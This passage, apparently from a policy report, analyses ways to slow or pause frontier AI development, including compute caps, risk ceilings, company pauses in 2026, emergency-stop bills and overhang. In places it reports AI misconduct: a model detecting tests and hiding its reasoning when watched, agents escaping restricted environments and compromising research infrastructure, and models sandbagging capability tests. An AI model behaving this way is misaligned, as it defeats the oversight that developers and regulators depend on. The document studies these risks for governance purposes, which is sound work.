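The alternative rule would allow companies to use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still train a new model and sell it immediately. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic chose for itself, the loop in which a model helps build its successor could in principle run 26 times a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year, and a nine-month wait would allow four in three years.

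Auditors would have to establish when each model finished training and whether a particular use of it counted as AI research. The date is hard to fix because companies update their models constantly. Unless a significant update restarted the clock, a company could keep improving an old model and using it for research. The second judgement is harder. A company could use a new model to repair its billing system, which isn't AI research, and then to repair the software that runs training. It might also hire an outside firm to do research with the new model as an ordinary customer.

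AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify these uses with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give them up if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Losing them would delay some safety research. Chen and colleagues used a recent model to correct faults in other models, and under a strict version of the rule, safety researchers would have to wait nine months for such a tool.

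The group's model projects faster progress under this rule than under the compute floors while capabilities are low, and slower progress once they are high. The difference makes sense because a nine-month-old assistant is much worse than a new one only if models are improving quickly. The rule would therefore be a small burden if AI turned out to contribute little to research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept it. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. The public would usually have a new model for months before the company's researchers could use it, which would reverse the present order and give society more warning.

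### A ceiling on risk

Limits on compute or on the age of models slow a company even when its work is safe. As a longer-term solution, AI Futures Project prefers to limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors would examine a company's safety case and internal operations, then estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a ceiling.

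Under a risk ceiling, a company with a strong safety case could move faster, and one with a weak case would have a reason to improve it. Companies might agree to use safer algorithms that were only a tenth as efficient, because this would make it easier for each to stay under the ceiling. If a company caught a model trying to secure its successor's loyalty, a risk ceiling would put pressure on the company to stop using the model until it had a remedy, whereas a compute limit would only slow the company down.

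AI Futures Project illustrates the idea with a period of 18 months, the time AI might take at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Its hypothetical assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%. They think regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group calculates that three frontier companies could then each run an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

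If the companies' risks are independent, the chance that all three get through a month without disaster is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. The chance that they get through 17 months is 0.97 to the 17th power, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe. The table shows how the total risk changes with the ceiling and with time.

| Monthly ceiling for each of three companies | Total risk after 12 months | After 17 months | After 36 months |
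| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 30% | 40% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 23% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 5% | 10% |

Under a monthly ceiling on risk, a longer slowdown allows more total risk. If a slowdown stretched the dangerous period to three years and every company stayed at the 1% limit, the total risk would reach 66%, not far below the 75% for going at full speed. A risk budget for the whole period would avoid this, because a company that took longer would have to run a lower risk each month.

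The total also depends on how independent the companies' failures are. If the three companies used such similar methods that they would all fail or all succeed, the total after 17 months would be only about 16%. Even if every assessor is right about every company, the true total is probably between 16% and 40%.

A 1% ceiling is also extremely high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over the month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the outcome would be far worse. AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks even 1% might be very hard to achieve while AI is changing so quickly.

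More seriously, nobody can check such estimates against experience. Aviation engineers can learn from millions of flights, but there has never been an AI takeover. If each of the three companies ran a 1% monthly risk, the chance of a year without disaster would be about 70%. If the true risk were 3%, that chance would still be about 33%. Assessors would therefore learn little from a quiet year about whether they had underestimated the danger threefold. METR, which tests frontier models, has published a risk report based on companies' internal information, but it did not attempt a numerical estimate.

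Assessors would also have trouble gathering evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The event assessors must predict is also hard to define. An early sign of takeover might be that a chief executive could no longer switch off the company's data centre, and a late one that a billion people were dead. The late sign is easier to agree on, but by then a government may be unable to act.

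Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias in either direction would be hard to prove, whereas an auditor who takes a bribe to ignore a compute violation leaves clearer evidence. Carlsmith treats restraining development and evaluating its risks as separate abilities. A risk ceiling makes restraint depend on evaluation, so it fails if the evaluation is bad, but a compute limit still works when nobody can agree how dangerous the models are. For the foreseeable future, risk estimates would be more useful for comparing companies assessed by the same people than as probabilities to write into law.

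### Combining limits and waiting for a trigger

Leicht concludes that sustainable pacing means combining input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence. The argument for combining them is good, since each has a weakness that another can cover. An input limit can begin early but does not restrict gains from better methods. A speed limit could restrict those gains, but would let a company advance slowly towards something dangerous. A safety gate could stop the company at that point if its tests worked.

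Leicht wants these tools ready because he expects governments to try pacing soon, whatever experts advise. Officials without a workable plan might shut down one or two laboratories, ban new models, or summon the chief executives and tell them that recursive self-improvement is forbidden. He also doubts that the continuous oversight in some congressional bills could keep up, since it relies on regular reports and a lot might happen between quarters. He suggests that even people who favour rapid progress should welcome moderate pacing, because if AI advances so fast that politicians panic, they may take control of the industry away from the companies.

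IFP's plan would move staff and compute out of automated AI research only if that research crossed thresholds set by the government, which would first identify the kinds that could cause severe harm. IFP does not think the current level of automation justifies such a shift. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines in advance, covering the thresholds, the human oversight required during automated research, and ways to move resources without ruining the companies. People who disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development could still agree on what to do if it does.

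IFP proposes five criteria for measures that governments could take now to prepare. They should:

- target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
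- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

These criteria also help test AI Futures Project's rules. The compute floors do well on the second criterion because they push companies to serve more customers. They do badly on the first and third because they cut all capability research and would do so even if the fears proved false. The nine-month rule does better on the third. Of the three, a risk ceiling does best on the first and probably worst on the fifth. All three could fail the fourth if they bound only American companies.

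A weakness of the if-then approach is that it avoids an unnecessary slowdown only by waiting for evidence, and IFP itself asks how much time exponential progress would leave policymakers to decide. The guidelines would also be flexible and would commit nobody to slowing down, so a government might start arguing about whether to act only after the threshold had been reached.

### Layered limits and a tax on deployment

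Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable but proposes a design in case it is. He starts from a single estimate that the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research compute, though he cautions that it covers one company in one year. The rest goes into experiments, synthetic data and failed attempts, which produce most of the improvements in method. If a government halved the compute for final training runs and did nothing else, it would cut research compute by only about 5%.

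*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better methods have been worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. If that continued, a developer could stay under an unchanged cap on training compute and, after a year, produce a model that would previously have taken about 3.5 times the permitted amount.

Calero would cap the total compute each company could use for research in a year. Below the cap, companies would pay a progressive tax on compute, with a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. A company could earn a higher research cap by getting a safety case approved, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

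Calero prefers caps for harms that appear suddenly beyond some level of capability, such as loss of control, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly. A tax allows the most valuable research to continue and raises money that a government can spend on adaptation, but it weakens over time because companies will pay more for compute as research becomes more profitable. He also considered tradable permits, as in carbon markets, but found them a poor fit because an hour of computing at a frontier laboratory isn't equivalent to an hour at a startup, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it.

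These limits would be harder to enforce than a cap on training runs alone, because research compute is spread over many small jobs. Companies track their compute use closely, so auditors could start with internal records. They could also subtract customer inference from the company's total compute, but that check would fail if the company labelled research as inference. A very large training run would be harder to disguise, which is one reason to cap such runs separately. A company might also split into several firms, each with its own allowance, unless the law counted related firms together.

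Even if everyone is honest, it can be unclear whether some compute counts as research. Calero's general principle is that it does if the company controls it and the results benefit research in some way. Even a perfectly enforced cap would restrict the leading companies most and let followers catch up, which would worsen dangers that grow with the number of developers.

For job losses, Calero proposes a different instrument, a tax on AI use that rises with the model's capability. A flat tax would also discourage weaker systems that help workers without replacing them. Calero assumes that stronger models are more likely to replace people, but he admits that this may be wrong and would introduce the tax only if the economic evidence supported it. If job losses depended on how much AI was used rather than how capable it was, he would make the tax flat.

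He is less confident in this part of his plan, with good reason. Regulators would struggle to rank models by capability, and if the tax were too high, businesses could run open-weight models on their own machines. The tax would also slow frontier development only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for it.

### Slowing early or late

A year of delay may be more useful at some times than at others. Calero describes a "critical window" in which preparation is most effective because models are close to a dangerous level but have not yet reached it. During this window, researchers can study systems that resemble the ones they fear, with help from more capable AI.

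Suppose that models will reach a dangerous level in 12 months and that the last three months are the critical window. A six-month pause now would move the window to months 15 to 18 without lengthening it. Halving the speed of progress from month 9 would stretch the window to six months and delay development by only three. The pause would help even less if unused chips and ideas accumulated during it and sped up progress afterwards.

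The projected effect of a constant cap on compute is disappointing because it would gain most of its time while models were weaker. AI Futures Project wants that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. Amodei also cares about when the extra time comes. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability".

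Spending longer near the danger level also carries risks, because thieves have more time to steal a model that is already valuable and dangerous abilities have more time to spread to other developers. Calero warns that a long period near that level can do more harm than good if people do not use it to prepare.

Nobody knows exactly when the window will open. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while in a simple METR forecast more than 99% of the tasks are automated by 2032. At AI Futures Project, individual median forecasts for Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. As thezvi observes, much of the disagreement about pacing comes from different expectations of how fast AI would advance without it. Someone who expects the milestone next year has little reason to distinguish between slowing early and slowing late.

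AI Futures Project gives reasons for slowing development before the milestone arrives. The government could change its mind in the meantime, or experts could still be arguing about whether AI had reached the milestone when it passed a more dangerous one. An early slowdown would set a precedent and teach auditors how to do the work. Development at full speed might also produce very capable models before companies could protect them from foreign spies.

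Calero presents an argument against building the power to slow development early: a government that has this power may use it even when another tool would be better. The forecasters at AI Futures Project disagree about slowing down aggressively right away. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would help slightly or make little difference. They all support a moderate trial, and they consider a safety floor of 5% to 20% the most useful one.

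That compromise follows from their reasons. A small scheme can provide practice, precedent and trained auditors without much early loss of progress. Only the arguments about security and about acting too late support a strong slowdown before the danger is clear.

A regulator who starts small still needs a way to tighten the limits quickly. Because officials may be too slow, Calero suggests automatic triggers, or a preset schedule that tightens or relaxes the limits unless someone overrides it. Possible triggers include the share of compute used for internal research, the measured effect of AI on researchers' productivity, and the growth in scores on capability tests.

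### Measuring the speed of progress

AI Futures Project suggests measuring progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. An index can be used to compare models that were given different tests, and it remains useful when the newest models get nearly everything right on the old ones. But it reflects only the abilities that the tests cover, and because it averages them, a model could become much better at hacking while its score rose only a little. A ten-point gain might also be far more dangerous at one level than at another. AI Futures Project therefore suggests a version that concentrates on risky abilities, especially AI research.

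Measurements in 2026 differed on whether AI progress was speeding up. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, whereas Epoch's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. The two results may not conflict, since one company can pull ahead on its own tests without changing the industry's trend. But a speed limit might have applied under Anthropic's figures and not under Epoch's. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

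Once scores have legal consequences, companies will have a reason to manipulate them. To avoid tighter limits, a company could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could often detect this by giving the model further training on the same kind of task. If its performance then improved far more than the training could explain, the original low score was probably deliberate. The group also recommends keeping the tests private so that companies cannot prepare for them.

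An index built from public models would miss the unreleased models inside companies, which matter most here, so auditors would need to see internal results. IFP wants companies to publish how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, how often people intervene in automated research, and how they divide their compute among tasks. But it would leave this disclosure voluntary, and a regulator could hardly enforce a speed limit with figures that companies could withhold.

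Even with full access, a regulator can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Calero's caps and AI Futures Project's compute floors apply before training, when a regulator can still prevent an unexpectedly large jump in capability. If a test reveals such a jump after training, the regulator can make the company wait before it trains or uses anything further, but the more capable model will already be on the company's servers.

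## Pauses and emergency stops

When a company already has a dangerous model on its servers, slowing down may not be enough, and the company or the government may want to stop the work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work after accidents, and members of Congress introduced bills that would let the government order a halt. The main difficulty is deciding when work may resume.

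### The parts of a pause

A pause needs a trigger, a scope, a means of enforcement, work to do in the meantime and a condition for restarting. In Krenchel's example of stock-market halts, the rules set all of these in advance. Except late in the day, American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. The condition for restarting is easy to write because the halt is only meant to give people time.

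An AI pause usually has the harder purpose of reducing some danger before work resumes. An event that has already happened, such as a break-in, can trigger the pause. But restarting requires showing that something will not happen in the future, which nobody can observe directly.

Legislators could end a pause on a set date, when a technical condition is met, or when a new institution is in place. Anyone can check a date, but the danger may be the same on the last day as on the first. A technical condition, such as a safety case that outside assessors accept, follows the danger more closely. But the pause becomes a ban if nobody knows how to meet the condition, and a company that judges its own case can end the pause when it wants. An institution, such as a new regulator with rules in force, may be ready long before the models are safe, and politicians can rush or stall the rules depending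 on whether they want the pause to end.

The rule also needs to specify whether the pause expires or continues if nobody makes a decision.

### The 2023 letter

The best-known proposal for a pause was vague about most of these parts. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists backed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If the laboratories refused, its backers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

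During the six-month pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody knew how to meet. It was also unclear which systems the pause covered, because there was no agreed measure of a model's power and OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 had used.

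No major company paused training in response to the letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have made little difference to his company at first. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Governments imposed no moratorium, though seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House the same month, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The letter may have helped bring about the commitments and the summit.

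By early 2026 the heads of two leading laboratories supported a pause or slowdown if others joined. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

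The companies that did stop work in 2026 mostly stopped alone, for short periods, after something had gone wrong.

| Company and time | What stopped | Restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 20 July | The service that ran isolated environments for training | Some training later resumed under tighter restrictions |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
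| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability and riskier training environments | After several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Planned for January |

The July shutdown came after OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes this pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the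 coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the company used the pause to expand its monitoring, train models to stay responsive to human oversight, and strengthen security where it develops them. It checked models' behaviour in smaller training runs before the largest one, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also said that the pause "did not halt all research".

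The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It also set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

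The flaws OpenAI found while training was stopped are the best evidence that a short pause can be useful. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, so fixing it also protected people outside the company. The test required running capable agents, which a stricter pause might have forbidden. But OpenAI may not have needed to stop training to find the flaws, since it could have run the same test at any time.

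The restart is harder to judge. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company losing time and money from the pause also decided when to end it. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after resuming. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI replied that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

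Anthropic described its summer pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Unlike the summer pause, its later delay to pretraining was not prompted by an accident, and the company announced the dates in advance. Knowing the dates makes the delay easier for outsiders to check, but the models may be no safer in January than they were in November.

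Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

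A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful competitor take the lead. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when rivals are close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The episode also shows how little a voluntary pledge binds a company, because Anthropic could rewrite its promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

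### When a joint pause breaks competition law

Companies unwilling to stop alone could agree to stop together, but that may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between rivals to limit output without considering whether it had benefits, and a promise between two laboratories to release nothing for six months would look much like such an agreement.

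The companies could argue that they were setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently. But safety is a weak defence for an agreement simply not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for the public.

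European law also covers agreements to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement kept cars dirtier than they might have been. An AI pause would have a better purpose, but it would also be an agreement between rivals on how far to improve their products.

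Companies can still pause individually and lobby together for a law requiring them all to pause. They can also warn one another about dangerous faults with little legal risk if they don't discuss prices, launch dates or computing plans. The legal risk becomes serious when one company's pause depends on another's promise to pause.

They would need the government's help to do that, and Amodei's plan already asks for it. The Justice Department can write a letter saying it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives them a defence in antitrust suits, and it was used this way for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety. The exemption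 would need to be narrow and temporary, with an official present at the meetings, since companies could otherwise use safety talks to protect their prices or keep out newcomers.

A law that ordered every company to pause would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

### Emergency orders under the Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lieu says officials have no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. The worldwide suspension of Fable 5 in June, which began with an order about foreign users, supports his argument.

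The sponsors' draft of 13 July covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of compute. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

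The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after deciding that one of four things had happened:

- someone or something had sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system had done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- it had hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
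- it had escaped control, for example by getting access to its own parameters without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate. Under the draft, the Secretary should also consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or returning customers to an earlier version. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue from the system.

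The draft has two important gaps, one in its trigger and one in its scope. The first is that none of the four incidents counts if it happens during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, but Congress could easily settle the point in the text. The sponsors almost certainly did not have the attack in mind, because they dated the draft three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The second gap is that the bill would not cover a laboratory with no customers, however dangerous its unreleased model was, unless the Secretary changed the definitions.

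The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary act before any incident, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That could prevent a disaster, but officials would have to act on a prediction. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. An incident is easier to prove, but by then it may be too late to act.

The draft also has no clause on when an emergency order ends. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. These steps help a company that thinks the order was wrong from the start, but they do much less for one that accepts the order, repairs the fault in two weeks and wants to resume,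 because the draft gives it no procedure for showing that the repair worked. A simple improvement would be for each order to lapse after a few weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons.

### A pause until a new department is ready

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause to start immediately, without waiting for an incident. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were in committee in November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

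The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that many in 2022, so the pause would probably reach every frontier model. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

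After that, companies would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the deception criterion might already rule out existing models, since researchers have found deceptive behaviour even in small ones.

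Violators of the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* also lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a term that usually means forced dissolution. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some in the industry objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies decide how much risk to take "is not how this works in any other industry".

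Like any fixed cap on training compute, the threshold would weaken as training methods improved. If methods kept becoming 3.5 times more efficient each year, then after two years a training run at the threshold would be equivalent to one using about 12 times as much compute today. The department could lower the threshold, but it would still be hiring staff during the pause.

The restart condition is the bill's weakest part. It is easier to establish whether a department has staff and rules than whether AI is safe, but staffing and rulemaking depend on politics at least as much as on safety. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because opponents wanted to change the agency first. A similar fight over the AI department would prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to AI. A president who wanted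 the pause to end could quickly appoint officials who would write lenient rules.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have tried both technical and institutional conditions for restarting paused research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The delay was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

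The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause, which had lasted about seven months, with precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. These included special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, though the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

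James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the scientists had exaggerated the danger. Others objected that the scientists had judged their own work and had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had not taken part, and in 1976 their city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until early the next year.

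The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had studied the risks and adopted a policy for such work, which took until 19 December 2017.

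NIH said the pause had at first stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted 10 of them. Virologists complained that the pause's broad wording had stopped useful work, such as developing animals for testing MERS treatments. The new policy required a special review before the health department funded the riskiest experiments. Supporters of tighter control considered it weak because the department reviewed only a handful of projects in the first five years, largely in secret. The policy also did not cover privately funded research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause until the government had written a stricter policy.

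The 1974 pause was short partly because the scientists had set a time for the meeting and had a plausible technical solution, a weakened bacterium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and none stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting. The 2014 pause had strong enforcement because the government controlled the money, but it ended only when officials had finished a policy. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a similar condition for restarting, and the government would first have to build a whole department. AI companies have no solution as simple as the weakened bacterium, so a technical condition for AI would be harder to meet than the one in 1974.

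### Overhang

Even a pause with a good restart condition could end badly if companies build up unused compute or know-how during the pause that lets them advance suddenly once they restart. This buildup is called overhang.

Suppose that each year the number of chips available for a training run triples, and better methods triple what each chip can achieve. Without a pause, the effective size of the largest run grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. If a government forbids runs larger than today's and then lifts the limit all at once, the size of the jump depends on how much the chip supply grew and methods improved during the pause.

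| Length of pause | Meanwhile | Possible jump in the first new run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | Chips and methods both improve as before | 1.09-fold |
| 6 months | Chips and methods both improve as before | 3-fold |
| 2 years | Chips and methods both improve as before | 81-fold |
| 2 years | Methods improve as before, but companies add no chips | 9-fold |
| 2 years | Methods improve at half speed, and companies add no chips | 3-fold |

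OpenAI's pauses of 2026 were therefore far too short to create much overhang. A pause of several years could create a lot, and society would then encounter the larger model without having seen any of the ones in between.

Supporters of a pause reply that the jump only brings developers to where they would have been anyway. In the example, the largest run after two years is 81 times today's size with or without the pause. No larger models are built during those two years, but researchers lose the chance to study the intermediate ones. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much safety researchers can learn from the models they already have.

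The real jump would probably be smaller than 81-fold. Companies learn to manage very large training runs by doing slightly smaller ones first, and the value of some improvements in method only becomes clear at large scale. Investors might also buy fewer chips during a pause. But they would still buy some, because companies need chips to serve customers and could later use them for training.

The worst design would stop only the largest training runs and leave research alone. If final runs use only about a tenth of research compute, as in the estimate Calero cites, companies could use the rest to improve their methods during the pause, with help from their existing models. Overhang would be smaller if the pause also covered research compute, or if the supply of chips stopped growing, as it might under the ban on new data centres that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed.

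A government could also lift the limit in stages. If it allowed the first new run to be three times the size of the last, and then another tripling every three months, companies would take nine months to use up an 81-fold backlog. Researchers could study each model before the next, and the government could stop again if one proved dangerous. Companies that expected a staged restart would also have less reason to stockpile chips, provided they believed the government would enforce the limits after the pause.

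## Friction for buyers and users of AI

Pauses, caps and release checks apply to the few companies that build frontier models. Governments and companies can also add friction for the many more people who use or buy AI. A user might have to wait, answer a question or confirm a choice. A law can require human decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, two people will generally have to confirm a match from a high-risk remote facial-recognition system before anyone acts on it. A public body might have to complete extra steps before buying an AI system.

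### Speed bumps for software

*Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) compares this kind of friction to speed bumps. Drivers slow down to avoid a jolt, which also protects pedestrians, and towns install bumps only on some streets. Software companies have removed most such obstacles online. Users can accept a contract they haven't read with one click, and endless feeds give them no natural place to stop.

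Frischmann and Benesch think companies will seldom restore these obstacles voluntarily, because most of them earn more when people keep clicking. They therefore want governments to require friction-in-design, meaning software features that delay people or make them do some work for a social purpose. They compare proposals by the type of friction, its effect on the user, how the software produces it, its purpose, when it applies and who controls it.

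One example of friction comes from WhatsApp, which limited forwarding after false rumours of kidnappings led to lynchings in India. Eventually, once a message had been forwarded at least five times, users could send it to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%, a figure that includes true messages as well as false ones.

*Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) applies a similar idea to AI. It classifies friction into four types, based on whether it restrains people or prompts them to act, and whether it serves a definite goal or opens up new possibilities.

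| Type | Purpose | Example for users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving me from myself | To help people resist an impulse | X asks people to read an article before sharing it |
| Questioning assumptions | To interrupt a habit | Grammarly highlights gendered pronouns in AI-assisted writing |
| Stimulating action | To prompt useful behaviour | Tesla's Autosteer requires drivers to hold the wheel |
| Deprioritizing efficiency | To make room for reflection or exploration | The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause |

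The framework helps a designer decide what a hurdle is for, but it is very broad. It covers both ChatGPT's advice to verify information, which users can freely ignore, and a pause in training, which doesn't change how anyone uses a product. Chen and Schmidt also offer examples rather than measurements.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Experiments have mostly tested friction as a way to reduce over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Psychologists call the usual remedy a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a task before they can continue. The idea came from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

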